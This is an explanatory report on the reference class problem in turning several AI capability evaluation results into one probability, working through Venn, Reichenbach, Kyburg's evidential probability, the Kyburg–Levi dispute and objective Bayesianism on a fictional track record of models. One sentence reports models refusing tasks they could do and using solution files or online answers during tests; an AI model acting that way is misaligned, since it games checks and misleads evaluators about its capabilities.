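# The reference class problem in combining different AI evaluation results into one probability

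## The problem, and an example to work with

A *reference class* is the set of cases whose observed frequency someone uses to give a probability for a single case. The reference class problem is how to choose that set. An insurer estimating the chance that a particular man will live another year can look up what share of men his age did so, or what share of people with his illness, or what share of residents of his town. The man belongs to all three groups, but their survival rates differ. Philosophers have disagreed about how to choose a reference class since the nineteenth century.

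People who test AI models run into this difficulty too. Before a company releases a model, someone may want to know how likely it is that the model can, for example, find and exploit flaws in a large piece of software. Thorough tests of that ability are slow and expensive, so the evaluator usually has only the model's scores on shorter tasks, its scores on the right tasks under a weak set-up, and the history of earlier models. Each of these puts the model in a different group of past cases, and the share of cases that turned out to have the capability differs between groups.

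### What a score is evidence of

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The result is usually the share of tasks that the model got right. This score depends heavily on *elicitation*, which is everything an evaluator does to draw out performance: the prompts, the tools, the agent software around the model, the reasoning settings, the number of attempts and any fine-tuning (further training on examples). *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), warns that poor elicitation can make an evaluator badly misjudge what a model can do. The score can be too low, because a model may have an ability that it does not display under default settings, or too high, if the evaluator tunes prompts on the same questions that produce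 the final score.

Most of the important questions are about something wider than the benchmark. In this report, a *capability claim* is the statement that a model solves at least half of a stated class of target tasks under the best elicitation known at a stated date. "At least half" is a convention, and another threshold would work as well. The task class and the date matter more, because without the class nobody can tell which results count, and without the date a better prompt could make a false claim true.

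A single benchmark score can't settle such a claim. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a capability as what social scientists call a construct, a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly the way they measure height. Evidence for it has to come from several tests together. If scores on one mathematics benchmark correlated no more strongly with scores on another than with scores on history trivia, the models might still be solving mathematical problems, but the scores would give no reason to infer a separate mathematical ability. Tests of models also share two common faults with tests of people, both described in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). They can leave out part of the construct, or their scores can depend on things unrelated to it. The International Network's guidance lists further problems that are specific to models,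 including models that looked up answers online, found solution files left in the testing environment, or refused tasks they could have done.

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, a paper that calls for evaluators to state a theory of capability, write the point as an equation. For one test question,

score = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + … + ε

where θ is the model's true level on the question, s(x) is a shift due to the phrasing, r(h) a shift due to settings such as sampling temperature (how much randomness goes into the output), g(c) a shift due to context such as the system prompt, and ε is random error. The dots stand for further influences. Classical test theory, the oldest statistical model of human testing, has only θ and ε, and most benchmark reports tacitly adopt it when they average the answers and stop there. The difference has a practical side. Running the benchmark a thousand times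 will average away ε, but if every run uses the same phrasing, settings and system prompt, it will leave the other shifts exactly where they were.

Even without such shifts, a benchmark contains only some of the questions an evaluator cares about. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates *benchmark accuracy*, the performance on the benchmark's own questions, from *generalized accuracy*, the performance across the wider population of similar questions. Capability claims are about generalized accuracy. Estimates of it are more uncertain, because they also depend on which questions the benchmark's makers happened to pick. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

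### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

"The model has a 60% chance" can mean at least three things: that its next attempt will succeed with probability 0.6, that it succeeds on 60% of attempts in the long run, or that a claim about its long-run success rate is true with probability 0.6. These three figures can differ greatly for the same model.

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, provide the statistical method. They assume that the model has a fixed probability of success on each question, which only an unlimited number of trials would reveal. (In their experiments on mathematics competitions, they used 80 trials per question as a stand-in for the true probability.) Because real evaluations have a limited number of trials, they start with a prior, a spread of probability over the possible success rates before any results come in, and update it on the results.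 The updated spread, called the posterior, gives an average and a margin of uncertainty.

A simplified example shows how the three quantities differ. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks drawn at random from the target class and solves six. If every long-run success rate from 0 to 1 was equally probable beforehand, the chance that it solves the next randomly drawn task is (6 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.58. The probability of the capability claim, that its long-run rate is at least one half, is 0.73. If the model instead attempts a hundred tasks and solves sixty, the chance of success on the next task rises only to 0.60, while the probability of the capability claim rises to 0.98. With unlimited trials and a success rate of exactly 0.6, the capability claim would be certain, but the chance of success on the next task would still be 0.60.

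An evaluator with a threshold in mind wants to know how probable the claim is, and an observed pass rate is a poor substitute for that probability. For example, a pass rate of 60% does not make the claim 60% probable.

Different patterns of failure can also produce the same long-run rate. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) shows this with a hand-made example of ten tasks and four attempts at each. In the first case, the model solves six tasks on every attempt and the other four on none. In the second, it solves nine tasks on some attempts but no task on all four. Both patterns can produce 24 successes in 40 attempts, a pass rate of 60%. But in the first case the model solves 60% of the tasks at least once and the same 60% every time. In the second, it solves 90% at least once and none every time.

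Real results show a milder version of this. NIST describes two sets of questions, one on reading small tables about penguins and one on spotting invalid arguments, and a group of models averaged roughly 83% on each. On the table questions, the models' results varied less between attempts at the same question, and more from one question to another, than on the argument questions.

So a capability claim has to specify how many attempts the model gets, which is part of elicitation. That number can determine whether the model counts as capable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the model's probability of success and counts a task as effectively out of reach below about 0.023. At exactly that probability, a hundred independent attempts would contain at least one success about nine times in ten. This amounts to solving the task only if someone could tell the right answer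 from the other ninety-odd, which might be possible for software with an automatic check but would not be for a research plan.

### Task, elicitation and date

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) breaks an evaluation into parts, including the task, the system under test (down to its version), the conditions it works under, the prompts and the metric. Two results labeled "software security" can differ in all of these. For combining results, most of the differences fall into three categories.

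Tasks differ in format, such as picking an answer from a list or writing a working program, and in length. A long task may need planning, tool use and repeated correction, and a model that does each step well in isolation may still fail at a task that takes fifty steps. Success on short tasks is some evidence about performance on long ones, but how much is an empirical question.

Elicitation differs even when the tasks are identical. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, more reasoning effort generally raises scores but costs more, and the gain varies by field. The provider also matters, since providers may offer nominally the same model with different context lengths (the amount of text it can take in) or with its numbers stored less precisely, which can materially change its capabilities. A success without cheating under a strong set-up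 shows that the model can do the task, but a failure under a weak set-up may mean either that the model lacked the ability or that the evaluator failed to bring it out.

The date of a result matters for several reasons. Newer models are trained differently, so the record of older ones may be a poor guide to them. Benchmarks also become less informative over time, because questions leak into training data and push scores up, or because the best models all score near the top and the benchmark no longer distinguishes them. Elicitation methods have improved since last year's models were tested, so an old record of failure may be out of date even for the model it describes. Evaluators can still use old results. Hariri and colleagues, for example, suggest that scores from an earlier version of a model could serve as prior evidence about a later one.

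### John Smith

The English logician John Venn illustrated the general difficulty with a man called John Smith. Smith is fifty, and Venn supposes that eight in ten men of fifty live another eleven years. It seems natural to put Smith's own chance at 0.8. Philosophers call this step *direct inference*, which means setting the probability for a single case equal to the frequency in a class it belongs to. But Smith has an indefinite number of other attributes, and each puts him in another class with its own frequency. In another version, Smith is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. Venn supposes that 98 in 100 men of thirty survive the year, compared with 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 people with cancer.

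Venn thought the problem was mild when one class lies inside another. Members of the narrower class resemble the individual more closely, so we can prefer that class as long as it has enough cases to give a stable figure. He thought this solution was unavailable when the classes only partly overlap. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but benefits nine in ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis), and that Smith, a consumptive Englishman, is deciding whether to go. Both figures can be true, and we can't tell from them whether nearly all consumptive Englishmen die in Madeira or nearly all recover. In practice, Venn would have used the figure for consumptives, because the state of a man's lungs probably affects his health more than his birthplace does. He admitted that this choice relies on knowledge beyond the two figures.

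He did not think the figures contradicted each other. Each describes a long series of people, and an insurance office could set Smith's premium from either table and be right on average over many customers, as long as the mix of customers stayed the same. This is less helpful to someone who has to judge one model and make one decision.

The problem's name comes from the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach. He wrote in 1949 that to find the probability of an individual future event, one must first place it in a suitable reference class, and that "an individual thing or event may be incorporated in many reference classes", which give different probabilities. Reichenbach identified probability with long-run frequency, which makes the problem hard to avoid, though the philosopher Alan Hájek has since argued that rival accounts of probability have it too.

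Like Smith, an AI model belongs to an unlimited number of classes, such as the models from its developer, the models of its size, and the models that passed a certain test last month.

### The track-record example

The following record and its numbers are fictional. The record is small enough to check by hand, and the methods in later sections all work on it.

An evaluator has data on 100 earlier models. Some time after each model's release, testers gave it a class of long target tasks, using the best elicitation known, and found out whether the capability claim was true of it. The claim was true of 30 models, so the *base rate* is 0.30. The base rate is the frequency in the widest class considered, before using any other facts about the case.

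An evaluator knows three things about a new model that nobody has yet tested thoroughly. It passed a set of shorter tasks with full tools. It failed the long target tasks under bare prompting, with no tools and no special preparation. It came out within the past year. Each fact defines a class of earlier models. For example, the release date defines the class of earlier models that also came out in the past year.

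| Class | Models | Had the capability | Frequency | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier models | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.22 to 0.40 |
| Class 1 (task): passed shorter tasks with full tools | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.74 |
| Class 2 (elicitation): failed the long target tasks under bare prompting | 50 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Class 3 (date): came out in the past year | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.75 |

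Each frequency is the share of models in a class for which the capability claim was true, not a pass rate on tasks. In class 1 the claim was true of 24 models out of 40, which gives 0.60 whether each of the 24 solved 51% of the target tasks or all of them. Direct inference from either class would therefore give the evaluator a probability for the claim, but the probability from class 2 would be one third as large as the one from class 1.

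Neither class is an obvious mistake. Class 2 covers the tasks in the claim, but with much weaker elicitation than the claim allows. Ten of its models failed when testers only prompted them, but later turned out to have the capability. Class 1 used the strong elicitation that the claim allows, but on different tasks.

We would naturally want to know the frequency among earlier models that share all three features with the new one. Those models form the *overlap class*, the cases that belong to two or more reference classes at once, but nobody recorded which models they were. A simple count shows that the totals in the table are not enough to work out this frequency.

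Of the 30 capable models, 24 are in class 1, 10 are in class 2 and 18 are in class 3. At most ten can be in all three classes, because class 2 has only ten. There could also be none, because six capable models are outside class 1 and twelve are outside class 3, so each of the ten in class 2 could be missing from one of the other two classes. Of the 70 models without the capability, 16 are in class 1, 40 are in class 2 and 12 are in class 3. At most 12 of these can be in all three classes, and there could be none, because the three counts add up to only 68 and the classes need not share any of these models. The number of capable models in the overlap doesn't limit the number of incapable ones, so the overlap could contain any combination of 0 to 10 capable models and 0 to 12 incapable ones.

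| Possible overlap | Capable | Not capable | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompting hid the ability | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Mixed | 6 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Success on short tasks did not carry over | 0 | 12 | 0.00 |

Every row fits every total in the record. Other whole numbers within the limits give frequencies in between, and the overlap might also be empty, in which case it has no frequency. The labels are only possible explanations for each arrangement, but which explanation is right affects how likely the new model is to be capable. It very probably is capable if bare prompting hides ability in recent models that handle short tasks well, and very probably isn't if the long tasks require something that the short ones don't test.

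The frequency of capable models is slightly more constrained in the overlap of two classes. Classes 1 and 3 contain 24 and 18 of the 30 capable models, so they must share at least 12 of them. They can share at most 12 incapable models, so the frequency in their overlap is at least one half. By the same reasoning, it is at least 0.2 for classes 1 and 2. For classes 2 and 3 it can again be anything. These lower limits do not apply to the overlap of all three classes, because it can consist entirely of the incapable models that two classes share.

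This is Venn's Madeira example with a third class added. In *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, Thorn reports that when two classes have good statistics but their intersection has none, philosophers widely follow Reichenbach in drawing no inference. Thorn rejects this view.

One might suspect that the conflict is only noise, since classes of 30 to 50 models are small. The Wilson intervals in the table are a check on that. Roughly speaking, a 95% interval holds the underlying frequencies that are reasonably compatible with the sample. With observed frequency p, sample size n and z = 1.96, its two ends are

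(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The formula treats the models in a class as independent draws from a larger population. Models from one developer often share data and methods, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than the formula implies. Taken at face value, the interval for class 2 ends at 0.33, well below the 0.45 and 0.42 at which the intervals for classes 1 and 3 begin, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation of the gap. Ten times as many models in every class, with the same proportions, would not close the gap. The evaluator would know the frequencies 0.60, 0.20 and 0.60 more precisely, but the frequency in the overlap could still be anything from 0 to 1.

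## Choosing a class by rule: the narrowest class and evidential probability

Reichenbach's own solution was to use the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics, and set the probability equal to the frequency in that class. Suppose a doctor knows that 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, and knows nothing about a patient called Eric except that he has jaundice. The doctor should then give hepatitis a probability of 0.8. If Eric also has a fever, and there are reliable statistics for jaundiced patients with a fever, the doctor should use those instead. The principle that a class takes priority over any wider class that contains it is called *specificity*.

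Bacchus, Grove and colleagues (1996) give the example of Eric in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*. They reject the rule as a general method but are impressed by how widely people agree with its answers in simple cases.

### The case for narrow classes

The best argument for specificity is that it makes probabilities more accurate. The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), so lower scores are better. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means people get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

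In the track-record example, an evaluator who gave every one of the 100 earlier models the base rate of 0.30 would have an average Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. If the evaluator instead splits the models by whether they passed the shorter tasks, the 40 that passed get 0.60, and the 60 that failed get 0.10, since six of them had the capability. The average score falls to 0.4 × 0.24 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 0.15. With exact frequencies, such a split can never make the average worse. It lowers the score by the average squared difference between the subclass frequencies and the overall frequency, which is 0.06 here. Thorn's *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes* shows more generally that, when all the relevant frequencies have exact values, a policy of preferring the more specific class gives optimal accuracy under every proper scoring rule.

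Exact frequencies are rare, though, and narrow classes tend to be small. Suppose the true frequency in a narrow class is p, and the evaluator estimates it from n models. Sampling error then adds p(1 − p)/n to the expected Brier score. Using a wider class with a known frequency q would instead add (q − p)². The narrow class is the better choice only if

(q − p)² > p(1 − p)/n

With p = 0.5 and four models, the wider class does better whenever its frequency is within 0.25 of the true one. This is why Reichenbach needed the word "reliable". Without it, the rule would lead to ever smaller classes, ending with the class that contains only the new model, for which there are no statistics.

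The accuracy argument is also about averages over many cases. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) distinguish estimating one individual's probability from making many predictions systematically. In their view, statistical tools help with the second problem but can't solve the first. An evaluator judging a single model faces the first problem.

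### Where the rule gives no answer

Hájek objects that "reliable" is vague. Nobody has said how many cases a class needs. Judging by the inequality above, that number is hard to set because it depends on how much the narrow class differs from the wider one, and the evaluator doesn't know this difference when the narrow class has few cases.

He also points out that two classes can be ranked by narrowness only if one lies inside the other, which is a bigger difficulty for evaluators. In the track-record example, specificity ranks each of the three classes above the full set of 100 models, but it can't rank the three against each other. Class 3 has fewer models than class 2 (30 versus 50), but that doesn't make it narrower in this sense, because many of its models may be outside class 2.

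For overlapping classes, Reichenbach advised using the class of cases they have in common. Here that is the overlap of all three, which has no statistics, so the rule gives no probability. In practice, following it means finding earlier models that share all three features and testing them. This is worth doing but may not help much, because the record could contain at most 22 such models, 10 capable and 12 not. If there were 22, the frequency of capable models among them would be 0.45, with a 95% Wilson interval from 0.27 to 0.65.

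A further problem is that almost any set can serve as a class. If we add the new model to the 70 earlier models that lacked the capability, the resulting set is narrower than the set of all models, and at most one in 71 of its members has the capability. If we add the new model to the 30 capable ones instead, the frequency is at least 30 in 31. Nobody would use either set, but their size and narrowness don't disqualify them. Bacchus and colleagues make this point by grouping Eric with the jaundiced patients who don't have hepatitis.

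Philosophers who built on Reichenbach's rule, including Henry Kyburg and John Pollock, responded by restricting which sets may count as reference classes, particularly by excluding sets defined with an "or". According to Bacchus and colleagues, this doesn't remove every artificial class, and it also excludes useful ones. Their example is Tay-Sachs disease, which they describe as affecting babies from two populations, Jews of East European descent and French Canadians from a certain area. If someone knew only that the rate was 2% in the two populations together, the restriction would prevent them from using that figure.

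### Kyburg's rules

Kyburg, an American philosopher, first published his theory of *evidential probability* in 1961 and revised it for decades. He agreed with Reichenbach that probabilities should come from known frequencies, but he gave each frequency as an interval and added rules for conflicts that specificity can't settle. In *The Reference Class*, Kyburg (1983) conceded that it was hard to be sure one had found the right class under his 1974 system.

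Haenni, Romeijn and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Logics and Probabilistic Networks*, give a later version, which works as follows.

1. Collect statistical statements. Each gives a lower and an upper limit for the share of a class that has some property, such as "between 45% and 74% of models that pass the shorter tasks have the capability".
2. Keep the candidates. A statement is a candidate if the new model belongs to its class and the property is the capability, or something that we know the model has if and only if it has the capability.
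3. Look for conflicts. Two intervals conflict if neither contains the other. The intervals 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.5 conflict even though they overlap. The intervals 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.4 do not, because one is just a more precise version of the other.
4. Apply *richness*. If two statements conflict, and one uses the full joint distribution of several features while the other uses only part of it, drop the one that uses only part.
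5. Apply *specificity*. If two remaining statements conflict, and the class of one lies inside the class of the other, drop the one about the wider class.
6. Apply *strength*, which Kyburg and Choh Man Teng called precision in their later work. Group each remaining interval with everything it conflicts with, then with everything that those intervals conflict with, and so on. For each group, find the smallest interval that covers all of it. The shortest of these covers is the answer.

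Richness is the least familiar of these rules. Kyburg (2013), in *Epistemological Relevance and Statistical Knowledge*, a 1980s conference paper that went online in 2013, illustrates it with a room of 100 balls, 50 of them black. Nine urns hold four black balls and one white ball each, and a tenth holds the other 55 balls, of which 14 are black. If someone picks an urn at random and then a ball from it, the probability of black is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 14/55, or about 0.75. The 50% figure for the room is correct, but it ignores how the ball was picked. Specificity doesn't help here because the relevant class contains pairs of urns and balls, so it is not a subset of the balls in the room.

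Strength is the most controversial rule. It can favor a wider class with precise statistics over a narrow class with vague ones. Kyburg defended this in *Semantics for Probabilistic Inference* (2013) with the example of a Mormon applying for insurance. He thought the insurer could keep using the death rate in a broader class unless it knew that the rate among Mormons was different. Bacchus and colleagues give an example in which specificity alone does badly. If 70% to 80% of birds chirp, and all we know about magpies is that between 0% and 99% of them do, specificity gives a probability of 0 to 0.99 that a magpie chirps, which would be an odd answer. The magpie interval contains the bird interval, so the two don't conflict, and strength gives 0.7 to 0.8.

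This also partly answers Hájek's complaint about "reliable". Suppose the new model's developer has released two earlier models, one of which had the capability. The Wilson interval for that class runs from 0.09 to 0.91. It contains the intervals of all the larger classes in the track-record example, so it conflicts with none of them and has no effect on the answer. No one has to decide how many models are enough, but the rules still depend on a judgment about reliability because someone has to choose the confidence level for the intervals.

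### The rules applied to the track record

Kyburg's statistical statements describe whole populations, and a count from a sample is only evidence for them. The evaluator therefore has to accept the 95% Wilson intervals as true statements about models in general before comparing them in pairs.

| Pair | Conflict? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All models (0.22 to 0.40) and class 1 (0.45 to 0.74) | Yes | Drop all models, the wider class |
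| All models (0.22 to 0.40) and class 2 (0.11 to 0.33) | Yes | Drop all models, the wider class |
| All models (0.22 to 0.40) and class 3 (0.42 to 0.75) | Yes | Drop all models, the wider class |
| Class 1 (0.45 to 0.74) and class 2 (0.11 to 0.33) | Yes | Keep both, since neither class contains the other |
| Class 2 (0.11 to 0.33) and class 3 (0.42 to 0.75) | Yes | Keep both, since neither class contains the other |
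| Class 1 (0.45 to 0.74) and class 3 (0.42 to 0.75) | No, the second interval contains the first | Keep both |

Richness does not apply, because the record gives separate totals for the three features and no joint figures. Specificity removes the full set of 100 models, so we apply strength to the three remaining intervals. Class 1 conflicts with class 2, so any group that includes one must include the other. Class 2 also conflicts with class 3, so the group must include class 3 too. We get the same group whichever class we start from, and the smallest interval that covers all three is 0.11 to 0.75. This is the evidential probability that the new model has the capability, given these four classes.

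The resulting interval depends somewhat on the confidence level. With 99% intervals for the classes, it would be 0.09 to 0.79. Even unlimited data with the same frequencies would narrow it only to 0.20 to 0.60, because the remaining width comes entirely from the disagreement between the classes.

### Is the answer too wide?

An interval from 0.11 to 0.75 is not much help to someone deciding whether to release a model. Bacchus and colleagues make a harsher version of this complaint, using an imagined patient called Fred who smokes heavily and has high cholesterol. Heart disease develops in 15% of people with high cholesterol and 9% of heavy smokers, but there are no figures for people in both groups. Bacchus and colleagues report that Kyburg's system gives Fred an interval from 0 to 1, which gives no information about his risk. They think a person still needs guidance when the evidence conflicts,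 and that the answer should combine the two figures.

They cite Kyburg's books and papers from 1974 and 1983, and for those versions the criticism seems fair. Loui (2013), in *Computing Reference Classes*, a workshop paper from 1986, describes the system as it was then. If two classes conflicted and neither was more specific, neither was usable, and one had to look for a third. Loui suggested building the third class out of pairs, with one member from each original class, and keeping only the pairs whose members agree on whether they have the property. If the two frequencies are x and y, the frequency in the new class is

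xy / (1 − x − y + 2xy)

For class 1 and class 2 this gives 0.27. Kyburg endorsed this approach but later dropped it because of counterexamples. The formula fails in Fred's case because it treats every frequency below one half as evidence against the disease, even one far above the rate in the general population. With x = 0.15 and y = 0.09, it gives 0.017, so a smoker with high cholesterol would be much less likely to get heart disease than smokers in general or people with high cholesterol in general.

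By 1991 Kyburg had settled on the covering interval. *A Modification to Evidential Probability* (Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg, 2013), a 1991 conference paper, describes this rule and proposes a change to it. Under the covering rule, Fred's probability is between 0.09 and 0.15, which is precise enough to use but may well be wrong. If smoking and high cholesterol each raise the risk of heart disease above the general rate, someone with both could easily have a risk above 15%. Similarly, class 1 and class 3 in the track-record example each have a frequency of 0.60, twice the base rate, so the frequency among models in both classes might be considerably higher than 0.60. The covering rule can't take this into account because specificity has already removed the base rate before the rule applies.

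Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg were worried about a different fault, that weak evidence could spoil strong evidence. In their example, someone wants to know whether some berries are good to eat. The berries are red and soft, they come from a certain region, and it is a rainy day. The person knows these figures:

| Berries | Share that are good to eat |
|---|---|
| Red | 70% to 90% |
| From this region | 70% to 75% |
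| Picked on rainy days | 30% to 50% |
| Soft | 35% to 45% |

Kyburg's rule covers all four intervals and gives 0.30 to 0.90. But the interval for red berries contains the one for the region, and the interval for rainy days contains the one for soft berries. The modified rule keeps the narrowest interval, discards every interval that contains it, and repeats this with the rest. It then covers only the intervals it kept. For the berries, those are the intervals for the region and for soft berries, so the answer is 0.35 to 0.75.

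Before the overlap of classes 1 and 3 is considered, the modification barely changes the answer in the track-record example. Class 3 drops out because its interval contains that of class 1, and the answer becomes 0.11 to 0.74. The record also implies that at least half of the recorded models in both classes had the capability, however the models are arranged. Allowing for sampling error, this supports the loose statement that between 31% and 100% of such models in general are capable. A strict application of Kyburg's rules would include this statement. Its interval contains those of classes 1 and 3 but conflicts with that of class 2, so under the older rule the answer must cover it and widens to 0.11 to 1.00. The evaluator has worked out one more true fact from the record and gets a less useful answer. Under the modified rule the answer remains 0.11 to 0.74, which seems a clear improvement.

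Neither rule produces a narrow interval when precise figures disagree, and Kyburg didn't think one should. He discusses a man who is both a Quaker and a Republican, in a case where 90% of Quakers and 20% of Republicans are pacifists. The share of pacifists among Republican Quakers could be anything, and Kyburg wrote that it is "not entirely unreasonable" for conflicting information to leave us in ignorance. He added that we sometimes feel we can do better, but he doubted that any completely general method for doing so was credible. Thorn thinks an informative conclusion is often possible and offers a formula for reaching one.

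Kyburg's reply is a good answer to people who insist on a single number, but it doesn't fully justify the covering interval, because the frequency in the overlap could fall outside it. In the track-record example, that frequency could be 0 or 1, and both are outside the range from 0.11 to 0.75. Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg acknowledge in a footnote that a property can be common in two classes and very rare among the cases that belong to both. The interval therefore shows how far the available statistics disagree, but it isn't guaranteed to contain the frequency among models like the new one. Using it as a probability requires assuming that the frequency in the overlap is no more extreme than the frequencies in the classes that form it.

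### The dispute over conditionalization

The strength rule was also central to a long argument between Kyburg and Isaac Levi. In their standard example, 90% of Swedes are Protestants, and a Swede called Petersen lives in a town where the share is known only to be between 85% and 95%. Kyburg would assign a probability of 0.9 to Petersen being a Protestant, since the town's interval contains the national figure. Levi would assign the interval from 0.85 to 0.95, because he held that we should always use the narrowest class to which we know the case belongs, however vague its statistics are.

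Levi (2002), in *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View*, shows that this difference can be large. One urn contains 90 black balls and 10 white ones, and another contains 10 black and 90 white. Someone chooses an urn by a method unknown to Smith and draws a ball from it. Smith wins if the ball is black and from the mostly black urn, or white and from the mostly white urn. Each urn has 90 winning balls out of 100, so his probability of winning is 0.9.

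Smith then sees that the ball is black. He has now won if and only if it came from the mostly black urn. The proportion of black balls that come from that urn depends on how often the person chooses it, which might be always or never, so the interval for black draws is 0 to 1. That interval contains 0.9, so there is no conflict, and under the strength rule Smith's probability of winning stays at 0.9. His probability for the mostly black urn, which was anywhere between 0 and 1 before the draw, is therefore also 0.9.

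This violates *conditionalization*, the standard Bayesian rule that the new probability of a claim should be its earlier probability conditional on what one has learned. If Smith's earlier probability for the mostly black urn was c, then after seeing a black ball it should be

0.9c / (0.9c + 0.1(1 − c))

This equals 0.9 only if c was 0.5, and is about 0.08 if c was 0.01. Levi allowed people to hold a set of probabilities when the evidence does not single one out, but he wanted them to conditionalize every member of the set. Smith began with every value from 0 to 1, so by Levi's rule he should still have that full range after one draw. Levi complained that Kyburg's theory gives "something for nothing".

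The example carries over to tests of AI models. Suppose a test gives the right verdict on 90% of capable models and on 90% of incapable ones, and the new model passes. If the evaluator knows nothing about how common the capability is, the strength rule gives a probability of 0.9 that the model has it. But suppose the evaluator knows that 30% of models have the capability. Then 27% of all models are capable and pass, 7% are incapable and pass, and the frequency of capable models among those that pass is 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79. Kyburg's rules also give 0.79, since that figure conflicts with 0.9 and comes from a narrower class. So Kyburg and Levi agree when the base rate is known. When it isn't, Kyburg's answer is what a Bayesian would get by assuming a base rate of one half, which could be far too high for a rare and dangerous capability.

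Levi's argument for conditionalization starts from bets that are called off under some condition. Suppose several options all pay the same amount if the ball is white. It then seems that this amount should not affect which option Smith prefers, and that he should keep the same preference when he learns that the ball is black. If he does, his new probabilities are his old ones conditional on black. Levi accepted that this argument would not persuade Kyburg, who had already given up the more basic principle that a rational person's beliefs should include everything that follows from them.

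Kyburg thought the conflict counted against the Bayesians. He argued in *The Basic Bayesian Blunder* that their principles are inconsistent with direct inference, and that we should keep direct inference and accept Bayesian methods only where they fit within it. He also objected to Levi's alternative, which relies on objective chances for kinds of trials, whereas Kyburg used only frequencies. If Petersen is drawn at random from the Swedes, we can move from the frequency of 0.9 to a chance of 0.9, but Kyburg argued in *Levi, Petersen, and Direct Inference* that this step leads to trivial results if we apply it generally.

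The philosopher and statistician Teddy Seidenfeld sided with Levi on conditionalization. In *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, he stresses the difference between imprecise probabilities, which a person has but has not fully worked out, and indeterminate ones, where the person is not committed to any single value. Levi's sets of probabilities are indeterminate, so Smith's range from 0 to 1 contains no true figure that he could find by thinking harder. Kyburg's theory still has defenders. Peden (2017), in *Confirmation, Decision, and Evidential Probability*, calls it a neglected tool and applies it to several problems about evidence on which he finds Bayesian accounts inadequate.

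An evaluator who follows Reichenbach's advice and tests models from the overlap may have to take a side in this dispute. Suppose ten earlier models share all three features with the new one, and five of them have the capability. The Wilson interval for these ten runs from 0.24 to 0.76, and Levi would use it. Under Kyburg's rules, it conflicts with the interval for class 2, which is eliminated because class 2 is wider than the overlap. It doesn't conflict with the intervals for class 1 and class 3, because it contains both. The strength rule then selects the narrowest of the three remaining intervals, which is the one from 0.45 to 0.74 for class 1. The ten results therefore eliminate class 2, but the final interval is based only on 40 models that share just one known feature with the new model. Kyburg could reply that nothing in the ten results shows that the overlap differs from class 1.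 But nothing shows that it is the same either, and the low frequency in class 2 is some reason to expect a difference.

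## Fitting the evidence and otherwise staying neutral: objective Bayesianism

Kyburg's rules leave the evaluator with an interval from 0.11 to 0.75, but some decisions need a single number. *Objective Bayesianism* provides one. It is the view that degrees of belief should fit the evidence and otherwise be as even as possible. Jakob Bernoulli reasoned this way in a book published in 1713, after his death. He imagined hearing that one of three ships that had left port had sunk. If he knew nothing else, he would suspect each ship equally. But if he remembered that one of them was rotten, badly equipped and under an inexperienced captain, he would think that one more likely to have sunk.

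### Williamson's three norms

The philosopher Jon Williamson has developed a version of the view that deals directly with reference classes. *Objective Bayesianism, Bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism* (Williamson, 2009) sets out three norms. Degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. They should also stay within any limits set by known frequencies or known chances (physical probabilities of single events), a norm called *calibration*. Within those limits, they should be as middling as possible. If all we know is that rain follows days like today between 70% and 80% of the time, calibration requires a probability of rain between 0.7 and 0.8, and the last norm selects 0.7, the value closest to 0.5.

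*Entropy* makes "middling" precise. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally probable. With two outcomes and natural logarithms, it is 0.69 when each has a probability of 0.5, 0.61 when one has 0.7, and 0.50 when one has 0.8. The *maximum entropy principle* is to choose, from all the probability distributions that fit the evidence, the one with the highest entropy. For a claim that is either true or false, this means choosing the probability nearest to 0.5 that fits the evidence.

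Williamson's main argument for this principle is that it limits the worst expected loss. He uses a logarithmic measure, but the Brier score from the previous section can also illustrate the argument. Suppose the chance that a claim is true lies somewhere between 0.11 and 0.75. Stating 0.5 gives an expected score of 0.25 whatever the chance is. Stating 0.3 gives 0.13 if the chance is 0.11, but 0.39 if it is 0.75. Every answer except 0.5 has a worst-case expected score above 0.25.

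Williamson (2005), in *Philosophies of Probability*, also mentions efficiency and scientific objectivity, but considers caution the most decisive reason. In his example, a patient has either meningitis or flu, and no evidence favors either. A doctor who gave meningitis a probability of zero would ignore it, which could be disastrous. This is a good argument against zero but a much weaker one for 0.5, since a doctor who gave meningitis a probability of 0.1 would presumably still treat it as a serious possibility. A middling probability also protects equally against bad scores in either direction, but overlooking a dangerous capability may be far worse than wrongly believing one exists.

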